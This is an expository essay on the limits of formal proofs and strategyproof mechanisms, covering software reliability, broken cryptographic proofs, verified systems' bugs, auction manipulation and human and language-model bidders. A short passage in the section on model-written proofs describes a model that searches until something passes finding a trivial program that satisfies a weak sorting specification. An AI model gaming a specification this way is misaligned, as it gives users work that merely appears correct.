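van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, accept that severity matters and try to give it a Bayesian meaning. For them, a test is severe if the hypothesis makes specific, risky predictions, because such a test can be expected to produce stronger evidence. Mayo answers that this only describes the test beforehand. Once the data are in, their measure of the evidence is the same whether or not the test was severe.

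She also warns against comparing a claim with only one alternative. A single white swan strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests whether the figure is 90%. Estimates based on planted flaws can lead to the same mistake, because a failed search may be strong evidence against flaws like the planted ones but very little evidence about any other kind.

### The probability of perfection

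*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions on how to judge critical software. People who hold the statistical position accept only failure rates estimated from realistic testing or use. Perfectionists look for convincing signs that the software has no defects, such as careful development, inspections and formal proofs. Industry leans towards perfectionism, often without saying so. People who build life-critical software tend to think that an extra check raises the chance that no dangerous defect remains, and rarely think of it as lowering a failure rate.

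One equation connects the two. Let *P* be the probability of perfection, or of having no relevant flaw, and let *f* be the failure rate if the system does have one. Assuming that uses are independent, the probability that the system gets through *T* uses without failing is

$$S(T) = P + (1-P)(1-f)^T.$$

A perfect system always survives, while a faulty one survives only if it happens to avoid failure *T* times in a row. As *T* grows, the faulty system's chance of surviving shrinks towards zero, but the overall probability of survival, *S*(*T*), never falls below *P*, the probability that the system is perfect.

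Bertolino and Strigini compare three systems. A reactor's shutdown system might face two demands a year for 30 years, or 60 in total. Four hundred airliners of one type, each flying 300 times a year for 30 years, make 3.6 million flights. A million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, make 3 billion trips. The table gives the chance that a critical system never fails over each of these periods, assuming that *P*, the probability that it is perfect, is 0.

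| System | Uses | *f* = 1 in 1,000 | *f* = 1 in 10 million | *f* = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown system | 60 | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Airliner | 3.6 million | About 0% | 70% | 99.6% |
| Car | 3 billion | About 0% | About 0% | 5% |

Testers can realistically demonstrate a low enough failure rate for the reactor. For the airliner, a 90% chance of no failure requires *f* to be below about 3 in 100 million. Demonstrating that by the 3/*N* bound would take roughly 100 million test flights without a failure. For the car, *f* would have to be nearly a thousand times lower than for the airliner.

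If the probability of perfection, *P*, is 0.9, the chance of never failing is at least 90% in all three cases, whatever *f* is. The airliner's chance rises from 70% to 97% when *f* is 1 in 10 million, and the car's rises from 5% to just over 90% when *f* is 1 in a billion.

Bertolino and Strigini wrote about accidental failures, but the equation is also useful for thinking about attackers. Once an attacker knows how to trigger a flaw, *f* is effectively 1 and the chance of surviving falls to *P*.

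A high value of *P*, the probability that no flaw exists, is hard to justify. A failed search raises it, but the prior and the search's detection power limit by how much. A developer's record could help too. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for track records, if eight programs were known to be flawless, a similar ninth would have a 90% chance of being flawless. Bertolino and Strigini note that relevant statistics could be collected, such as how often a given checking method has missed defects, but that nobody was doing so.

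They think a claimed chance of perfection above 90% is plausible only in narrow cases. One is a very simple and very carefully checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. Another is a claim limited to one kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. For most software, from word processors to telephone exchanges, they consider the chance of perfection negligible.

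They also object to relying on perfection alone, because being 99% sure that a system is perfect does not indicate how badly it would behave if it is not. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996, had a defect that made the loss certain. A single realistic test would have revealed a problem. The first software delivered for the Space Shuttle had a fault that caused a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in 100. About 300 realistic start-ups would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

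## What does a proof establish, and how do proven systems fail?

Bertolino and Strigini would accept that a system is very probably free of one kind of failure if a formal proof rules that kind out. But researchers have broken several systems with published security proofs, often without finding any mistake in the proofs' logic.

### The parts of a proof claim

A proof is about a mathematical description of a system, not about the running system. Call the description *M*, the threat model *T*, the remaining assumptions *H* and the specification *S*. The proof shows that

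$$M, T, H \vdash S,$$

which means that *S* follows from *M*, *T* and *H* by valid steps of logic. People who rely on the system need more than this. The running system has to behave like *M*, real opponents have to stay within *T*, the assumptions in *H* have to be true, and *S* has to be strong enough for the purpose.

| Part of the claim | In the second-price auction |
|---|---|
| Specification | No bidder gains by bidding anything other than the item's value to them |
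| Model of the system | The highest bid wins and pays the second-highest bid |
| Threat model | One bidder, who may know every rival bid but can't collude |
| Assumptions | A bidder cares only about the item's value minus the price |
| Derivation | The comparison of *v* with *B* in three cases |
| Checker | Anyone who reads the three cases |
| Match with the running system | The software really charges the second-highest bid |

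The faulty auction software from the first section fails only in the last row.

A proof assistant such as Coq or Isabelle can check a proof mechanically. A person writes the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows. This helps a great deal with software, where a proof can run to tens of thousands of lines. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, list what must still be trusted: the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware underneath. Engineers call these the trusted computing base.

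Machine checking therefore shows that the derivation is valid, provided that the checker works, but it does not settle the other rows of the table. A checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong property. It will also accept a proof of any conclusion from contradictory assumptions, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction.

### A dishonest user of the Needham–Schroeder protocol

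In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can decrypt it. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob. Bob replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Only Bob could have read Alice's number and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each seems to have good evidence of who the other is.

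The protocol went unbroken for 17 years. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe modelled an intruder who can intercept, replay and forge messages but can't break the encryption. The intruder is also an ordinary user of the network, so other users may start sessions with them. FDR, a program that explores every sequence of steps a small system can take, confirmed that when Alice starts a session with Bob, she can be sure she is talking to him, but it also found that Bob can't be sure he is talking to Alice. If Alice starts a session with the intruder, the intruder can relay parts of the exchange to Bob and persuade him that Alice is contacting him.

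Lowe calls an earlier proof of the protocol's security incorrect. That proof used a logic published in 1989 by Burrows, Abadi and Needham, who stated that they made no attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants. The fault therefore seems to lie at least partly in the threat model, which covered hostile outsiders but not a legitimate user who cheats.

The repair adds Bob's name to the encrypted part of his reply. Alice, who thinks she is talking to the dishonest user, then sees the wrong name and stops. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol with one Alice and one Bob, each taking part in a single run. Lowe also proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one, so the exhaustive check covers systems of every size.

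Proofs of this type assume that encryption is perfect. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) defends the assumption by arguing that no protocol could be secure without it and that the aim is to find attacks that bypass encryption. The assumption still leaves a gap between *M* and any real implementation. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) narrowed that gap for the repaired protocol by proving it secure when implemented with standard encryption schemes that have their own security proofs.

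### An error in the proof of OCB2

A block cipher encrypts a short, fixed-length block of data, and a mode of operation is a rule for applying it to longer messages. OCB2 is a mode that hides a message and lets the receiver detect forgeries. Its designer presented it with a proof of security at a cryptography conference in 2004, and the standards body ISO adopted it in 2009.

In autumn 2018, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) described how to forge messages after seeing the encryption of a single message whose content is almost entirely known. According to the paper, researchers had studied OCB2 extensively and widely believed it secure because of its proofs. The attack didn't reveal the content of messages, but others soon extended it. By mid-November, *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) had shown that an attacker who can get chosen messages encrypted and decrypted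 can also recover the content of other messages. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying".

The researchers merged their reports, and Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, locate the fault in how OCB2 uses a component named XEX. The security of XEX depends on certain restrictions on how other parts of the mode may call it. If *C* stands for those restrictions, the argument for OCB2 needs both

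$$C \Rightarrow \text{XEX is secure} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \text{ holds whenever OCB2 uses XEX}.$$

The statement on the right is false, because OCB2 sometimes breaks the restrictions. Here the derivation itself was invalid, and human readers missed the error for 14 years. A faithful version of the proof in a proof assistant would have failed at that step.

Inoue and colleagues proposed repaired versions of OCB2 with new proofs, and reported in 2019 that OCB2 was being removed from the ISO standards. Their attacks don't work on the related modes OCB1 and OCB3.

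### A true theorem about Wi-Fi that promised too little

The WPA2 protocol encrypts traffic on most Wi-Fi networks. A laptop and a router that already share a password exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) recounts that researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake in 2005 and judged it secure.

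The laptop installs the key after the third message and starts to encrypt. Each encrypted packet also uses a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. The key and nonce together produce a stream of bits *k*, which the laptop combines with the message bit by bit. If the nonce repeats, two messages *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> meet the same stream:

$$c_1 = m_1 \oplus k, \quad c_2 = m_2 \oplus k, \quad \text{so} \quad c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

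Someone who records both encrypted packets and can guess *m*<sub>1</sub> can then work out *m*<sub>2</sub> without ever learning the key.

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker can make a laptop reuse nonces with the same key. The router resends the third message of the handshake if it gets no confirmation, because messages sometimes get lost. A laptop that received the message twice would install the same key twice and reset the nonce to zero each time. The attack, known as KRACK, doesn't reveal the key or let the attacker pose as the laptop or router in the handshake, so the properties from the 2005 analysis still held.

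In WPA2, the handshake and the encryption protocol had separate proofs, as Vanhoef (2017) points out in the conference slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. The encryption proof assumed that nonces do not repeat, but no one had shown that the handshake guarantees this, and no proof covered the two parts together. OCB2's published proof did claim to cover the combination of its parts, but it was wrong.

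Patching by informal argument was also unreliable. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the same researchers bypassed both and called for a formal model of the standard.

Cremers and colleagues built a model from the Wi-Fi standard, which runs to more than 3,000 pages. The model includes the four-way handshake, the group-key handshake, a power-saving mode involved in the later attacks, and the encryption itself. It also lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces instead of assuming perfect encryption. Without the patches, an automated tool called Tamarin finds KRACK in the model. With certain patches, Tamarin proves that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides.

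The reappearance of KRACK is a useful test of the model. The older analysis did not represent key installation, so a proof in it would have succeeded whether or not the vendors had fixed anything. The new proof covers the design of WPA2, but a particular router can still implement that design badly.

### An idealised hash function

Some proof systems let one computer, the verifier, check the result of a long calculation done by another, the prover, without repeating the work. The prover sends a message, the verifier answers with a random challenge, and the prover has to respond correctly. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir described a way to remove this live exchange. The prover computes each challenge itself by applying a hash function, which scrambles data into a short string, to everything sent so far.

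Security proofs for this method usually replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are truly random and which everyone can look up but nobody can describe. Suppose that a protocol has one challenge and that a false claim survives a random challenge with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>. A cheat can try many different opening messages and look up the challenge for each. After 2<sup>60</sup> attempts, the chance of success is still at most

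$$2^{60} \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-40},$$

or about one in a trillion.

Researchers had long known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a more natural example. Because a real hash function is a short public program, the calculation being checked can itself run it. Their attack uses such a calculation, which lets a cheating prover tailor a false statement to the challenge the hash function will produce. The security proof didn't cover this attack because it assumes a random oracle, which nobody could write into a calculation.

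Opinions differ on how much this matters. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, thinks the situation is still highly contrived, but accepts that the result makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, describes the protocols that the 2025 attack covers as natural and used in practice, and extends the attack to systems that generate the statement from a program. Many newer proof systems work this way, and an adversary may supply the program. Variants of two published systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable if the conversion from program to statement is flexible enough.

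Fenzi also repairs the system by computing the opening challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. The system is then provably as secure as the underlying protocol is for ordinary statements.

A random-oracle proof excludes every attack that uses the hash function only by looking up its outputs, but not attacks that use the function's code, as the 2025 attack does. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* calls the ideal models behind such proofs "bogus" because they can inspire confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. That seems too harsh, given the attacks these proofs do exclude.

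### Code outside the verified part

Software proofs can go further than protocol proofs by covering the program itself. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar keep copies of data on several servers. Their developers proved that the servers coordinate correctly even when messages arrive late or, in two of the systems, when machines fail. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues note in *IronFleet* that verification can in principle eliminate the subtle bugs such systems are notorious for. InfoQ (2015) quotes IronFleet's claim to rule out integer overflow, race conditions and bugs in rarely used code such as failure recovery.

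Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the three systems and found 16. They read the code, ran their own test cases, and used a fuzzer that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes, and returned false error messages.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi could lose data if it crashed while replacing a saved snapshot |
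| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code crashed or hung servers, in systems meant to keep a service running. The developers had assumed, for example, that the network never loses a packet, or that a disk write either finishes or doesn't happen. One crash occurred in code Verdi had generated from its verified part. When a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof showed that the function computes the right answer but did not cover how much memory it needs.

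IronFleet filtered out duplicate requests even though its specification did not require it, so users would not have noticed the gap. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the filter by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not cover duplicate requests. In Chapar, a check on a sample photo-sharing application tested a condition that the previous line had already guaranteed, so the check could never fail.

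The build tool's error was more serious. The tool stopped reading the prover's report at the line that counted errors, so it missed a later line showing that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with the wrong library files. As a result, the tool approved every program, including one that asserted an obviously false statement.

Testers can look for weak specifications through mutation testing, planting faults in verified code and checking that verification then fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly changed three IronFleet functions until it found a version that lacked duplicate filtering but still passed verification. The search took an average of 18 attempts for one function and about 8,000 for another. Simple sanity checks, which run the verifier on programs it should reject, exposed the fault in the build tool. Altogether,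 the team's tests can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### How well the verified parts have held up

None of the 16 bugs was in the coordination protocols that the three teams had verified, although Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for such bugs. Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs within a year, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But their search could find at least some bugs, because the same people using the same methods found them in other parts of the verified systems. They found none in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

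Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. Verified code can violate its intended property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier hides it. If a component has a 20% chance of containing a bug, and verification has a 5% chance of missing it, the chance of an undetected bug is 1%. This calculation assumes that the two mistakes are independent, but they may not be, because a developer who misunderstands the task can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the specification.

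A test of C compilers provides stronger evidence, because it used the same method to search for bugs in verified and unverified compilers. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If two translations print different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. They tested 11 compilers and, as Fonseca and colleagues report, found more than 325 bugs.

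Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, a compiler whose developers have proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Some were in the part that reads the source code, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Others involved the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers inside an instruction. In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no case in which the verified middle stages produced wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs of this kind in its middle stages. CompCert does less to speed up programs than its rivals, so it has fewer places to go wrong, but that seems unlikely to explain why they found no such bugs in it.

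The seL4 kernel is the best-known verified operating-system component. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. Early use had revealed 16 defects before the main verification work began, and verification revealed another 144. The proof specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, not counting the tools the team had to build. The proof assumes that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware are correct.

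Later work reduced that list by extending the proof to the compiled program. DARPA then put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional attackers full control of one compartment of its on-board computer, but they failed to break out of that compartment. The hardware assumption did not hold up as well. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many processors read memory that the kernel should have protected. The seL4 developers had to add a workaround for affected processors. The proof's model of the hardware did not include this behaviour, so the theorem remained true even on machines where the protection did not work.

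### Can anyone prove a program correct?

Computer scientists argued over this question for years before most of these systems existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, looked for holes, explained it to others and used the result in their own work, and rarely because of a formal derivation. Nobody treats proofs about programs this way, they said, because those proofs are long and tedious. They added that a real program's specification can be as complicated as the program, and that programs change constantly, which makes old proofs useless. Dijkstra, a strong advocate of proof, dismissed an earlier version of the paper as a "political pamphlet from the middle ages".

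Proof assistants have answered the complaint about tedium, since a machine can check every line and recheck it after each change, though people still have to repair the proof when a change breaks it. OCB2 also counts against relying on the judgement of colleagues, because its proof was still wrong after experts had studied it for 14 years. The complaint about specifications holds up better. IronFleet's developers and the people who tested it couldn't agree on what a correct server should do with a repeated request, and a proof checker can't settle that disagreement.

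The philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and only experience can show how physical things behave. He concluded that verification could never guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal, complaining that he had misrepresented what people who verify programs claim.

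Much of the disagreement is about what "correct" applies to. Fetzer is right that a proof of *M*, *T*, *H* ⊢ *S* doesn't guarantee how a machine will behave, as CompCert's processor model and Meltdown illustrate. But his critics are right that the derivation is still worth having, because it replaces doubt about millions of possible runs with doubt about a limited set of assumptions, which other people can read and test. In the systems that Fonseca's team examined, the assumptions that failed were mostly in a few hundred lines of code. Fetzer's objection also applies to testing, since a machine that passes a test may behave differently later.

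### Proofs that language models write

Language models have made formal proofs much easier to produce. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could turn more than 12,000 formal specifications into programs with machine-checkable proofs. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the language that IronFleet uses, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

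Such a success means that the program meets its specification, so wrong specifications now account for a larger share of possible failures. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof. A model that keeps trying programs until one passes may well find this one, because it is easier to verify than a program that really sorts. To rule it out, the specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

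Models can write specifications too, but in *Verina* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues found that the best model they tested got them right only about half the time. A specification counted as right if it accepted correct programs and rejected wrong ones. Current models are newer and may do better. A proof checker can't detect errors in a specification, so someone has to compare the specification with what users need or try it on programs that should fail.

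Many projects verify only a design and leave the programming to others. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* discusses this for Raft, the coordination protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it credits the formal specification with preventing a great many bugs. It also notes that the specification leaves out parts that working systems need. Programmers, whether people or language models, have to fill these in, and the result is only as reliable as their assumptions.

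## Do proofs about incentives hold for real participants?

An auction can be proved strategyproof and run on software that follows its rules exactly, yet still not work as its designer intended. The proof assumes that each bidder uses a single name and that the seller follows the rules. It shows only that bidders do at least as well by bidding honestly as by lying, so a designer who is counting on honest bids must also assume that bidders will realise this.

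### One bidder with two names

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several goods at once. Bidders state what each combination of goods is worth to them, and the goods go to whoever values them most in total. Each winner pays the loss that their presence imposes on the other bidders:

$$p_i = (\text{most the others could get without } i) - (\text{what the others get with } i).$$

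In a VCG auction, each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because the winner took part. With a single item, this is the second-highest bid, since the runner-up would otherwise have won. The auction is strategyproof as long as every bidder bids under only one name.

Suppose a seller offers two goods. The pair is worth $8 to Ann, but either good alone is worth nothing to her. Each good is worth $5 to Ben, so the pair is worth $10 to him. Ben wins both and pays $8, the value Ann loses because he takes part, so he gains $2.

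Now Ben registers a second email address and bids $5 for one good under each name. His two names together still beat Ann. Without the first name's bid, Ann would have won, because her $8 beats the second name's $5. With that bid, the others get $5 of value, from the good the second name wins. The first name therefore pays 8 − 5 = $3, and so does the second. Ben gets both goods for $6 and gains $4.

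Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, give a similar example in which a bidder pays 12 under one name and 10 under two. They point out that bidding under false names is easier than colluding, because a new email address costs almost nothing and sellers can hardly check who owns it. A proof that an auction withstands certain kinds of collusion may not cover false names either.

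A simulated adversary that tries every possible lie under one name would miss Ben's trick. It would find a maximum gain of zero, matching the proof's upper bound. This match would not independently confirm the proof, because the test and the proof share a threat model that leaves out the second email address. The regret figures for learned auctions have the same limit, because the searches behind them changed one bidder's bid and kept the number of bidders fixed.

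Changing the payment rule can't fix this without sometimes misallocating the goods. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for combinations of goods can both withstand false names and always allocate the goods in the way that maximizes their total value to the bidders. Their argument, a proof by contradiction, works with Ann and Ben's numbers.

1. Ann faces two separate people who each want a different good and value it at $5. The two people win. Either would also win by claiming a value of $3.01, since 3.01 + 5 is more than 8, and the auction can't charge more than the claim. Neither can therefore pay more than $3.01, or they would make the lower claim.
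2. Ben can imitate those two people, so the auction can't charge him more than $6.02 for both goods.
3. Suppose another bidder replaces Ben and values each good at only $3.50. The pair is worth $7 to this bidder, so it should go to Ann. But by claiming $5 for each good, the bidder wins both for at most $6.02 and gains at least 98 cents, so lying pays after all.

The VCG auction is safe from false names in some settings. Let *U*(*S*) be the most total value that a set of bidders *S* could get from the goods. Yokoo and colleagues show that false names don't help if newcomers *W* never add more value to a larger group *Z* than to a smaller group *Y* inside it:

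$$U(Z \cup W) - U(Z) \le U(Y \cup W) - U(Y).$$

Ann's bid breaks this condition. Adding one of Ben's names to Ann alone leaves the total at $8, but adding it to Ann and his other name raises the total from $8 to $10. The condition holds when all the goods are identical and no bidder values an extra unit more than the previous unit.

A seller can also accept some inefficiency. Selling everything as one lot turns the sale into a single-item auction, where a second name can only raise the price. But if two separate people want one good each at $5, the lot goes to Ann, and the sale produces $2 less value than it could have. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes a less drastic design that withstands false names and, in the paper's simulations, produced more total value than selling one lot.

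### A seller who invents a bid

The seller can cheat too. Suppose the two highest sealed bids in a second-price auction are $90 and $60. The winner should pay $60, but a dishonest seller can open the bids, claim that somebody offered $89, and charge that. The winner sees only their own bid and the price, so they can't tell that the $89 bid was made up.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder and can break the rules as long as no single bidder notices. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules. Their results cover auctions that maximise revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose private values are independent draws from the same distribution. As *An Auction Trilemma* summarises, no auction of this kind is sealed-bid, strategyproof and credible all at once, and for each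 pair of these properties, the only auction with both is a classic format.

| Auction | Sealed bids | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so an invented rival changes nothing. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and a seller who invents a rival risks losing the sale. Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller, and the price starts at $50, the most profitable minimum. One bidder drops out at $60. The seller could pretend that this bidder is still in and let the price rise to $70. The other bidder has a 75% chance of going that far, so the seller would earn $52.50 on average by bluffing, less than the certain $60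 from selling immediately. The seller in the sealed-bid auction doesn't face this risk, because they have already read the highest bid.

Proofs that an auction is credible rest on their own assumptions. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that if the seller alone knows what the item costs them, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, though an ascending auction can still be.

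An attack search that only submits bids can't expose a dishonest seller, because the test software plays the seller and follows the rules.

### People who misreport anyway

Even when everyone uses one name and the organiser is honest, many people don't follow the strategy proved to be best for them. Much of the evidence comes from deferred acceptance, a procedure that matches applicants to schools or jobs and is strategyproof for applicants. Applicants submit a ranking and apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, until there are no more rejections. Applying to a school in a later round doesn't hurt an applicant's chances, because the school will drop someone it was keeping if an applicant with higher priority applies.

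*The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2020) examines how applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel ranked their choices. Applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding, and they often ranked the unfunded place higher. An earlier version of the paper, *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, reports that a large fraction of applicants did this, although they were highly educated and had heard in many ways that honesty was the best strategy. According to the blog post *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), the researchers had designed and organised this match themselves.

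American doctors applying for residencies use a similar procedure. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), simulations suggest that an applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by misreporting, and the organisers prominently advise honesty. Yet 17% of applicants in a survey said they had submitted a dishonest ranking. In an experiment that paid medical students according to their results, 23% submitted one.

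Strategyproofness may not make people report truthfully more often. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) compared deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof, with two procedures that people can profitably manipulate. Participants often misreported under all three, and the rates of truthful reporting did not differ significantly. Parents and students misreported at similar rates, but students made more obvious errors, so the parents' misreports look more deliberate.

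Researchers disagree about who misreports. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?*, a review of evidence from several countries, links misreporting under deferred acceptance to lower cognitive ability and to expecting strong competition. Freer and colleagues found more misreporting among people with higher cognitive ability. Two of their three procedures reward some lies, which may explain part of the difference.

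### Making honesty easier to recognise

To follow the second-price proof, a bidder has to hold the rival bids fixed and compare an honest bid with a false one, case by case. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines a stronger property that doesn't require this comparison. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, wherever a participant could first depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

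An ascending auction meets this test. If a bidder values an item at $100 and the price is $60, staying in until $100 yields zero at worst, and quitting now also yields zero. A sealed second-price auction fails the test because an honest $100 bid yields zero at worst, while a $110 bid at best wins the item for almost nothing. The higher bid looks tempting unless the bidder realises that $100 would have won at the same price in that case.

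Experiments support the distinction. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, report that about half the bids in Li's sealed second-price auctions were honest and about 40% were too high. From Li's results and a later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, they estimate that people's bids were off by 9.3% of the average value in sealed auctions and by 3.5% in ascending ones. In ascending auctions where bidders couldn't see rivals drop out, bids were off by 5.8%, and the evidence for an improvement over sealed auctions was weaker.

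Designers can't always use this solution, because deferred acceptance has an obviously strategyproof version only when schools' priorities have a particular structure, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) note in *Engineering Simplicity*. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) tested ways of explaining the ordinary version. Many people learned to calculate the procedure's results without understanding that honesty was their best strategy. A description written to convey that property improved understanding, but its average effect on behaviour was small. The people who understood the property well nearly always ranked honestly.

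### Misreports that cost nothing

Misreporting in a strategyproof mechanism never gives a participant a better result than honesty, but it can give an equally good one. A student with no chance at the most popular school gets the same place whether or not they list it. In a second-price auction, someone who bids $108 for an item worth $100 to them loses money only if the highest rival bid is between the two. If that rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, the mistake costs 16 cents on average.

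Some apparent misreports may also be honest. An applicant might really prefer an unfunded place, perhaps to avoid obligations or to hide a need for money. Hassidim and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this explanation for the Israeli match. Applicants knew that nobody would publish their rankings, that the funding carried no obligations, and that receiving it was a sign of ability.

It is harder to rule out that the misreports were harmless. Weaker applicants misreported more, and someone with little hope of funding has little to lose by ranking the funded option second. They also had nothing to gain from misreporting, so the misreports still suggest they misunderstood or distrusted the procedure.

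Harmless misreports can mislead anyone who uses the rankings as data. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), research on school choice commonly assumes that families rank their favourite schools honestly and like every unlisted school less. The paper says this assumption lacks a solid theoretical foundation because it treats the length of a family's list as unrelated to the family's preferences. A school that many students want but think they can't get into may therefore look unpopular.

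### Language models as bidders and applicants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried language models as substitutes. Shah and colleagues tested five models. They spent less than $400 on more than 1,000 simulated auctions with GPT-4o, and estimated that a comparable human study would cost about $15,000. They reconstructed the human results from summary statistics because published experiments rarely include individual bids, so these results are approximate.

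The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average theoretically correct bid. In a first-price auction, the correct bid is below the bidder's value.

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Usual second-price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | Too high |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | Too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | Too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | Too low |
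| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | Almost none |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | Too low |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. They also did better in ascending auctions than in sealed ones wherever there were enough bids to compare. But their errors often differed in size from people's, and two of the three models usually erred in the opposite direction. A seller who used GPT-4o to predict second-price revenue would probably underestimate it.

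Zhu and colleagues asked models to write a short plan before each bid, and these plans help explain the low bids. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one.

More capable models may be worse substitutes for human participants. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, made almost no errors in these auctions, so its results don't indicate which format people would find harder. In ascending auctions, it stated the best strategy outright and never completed the price-by-price procedure.

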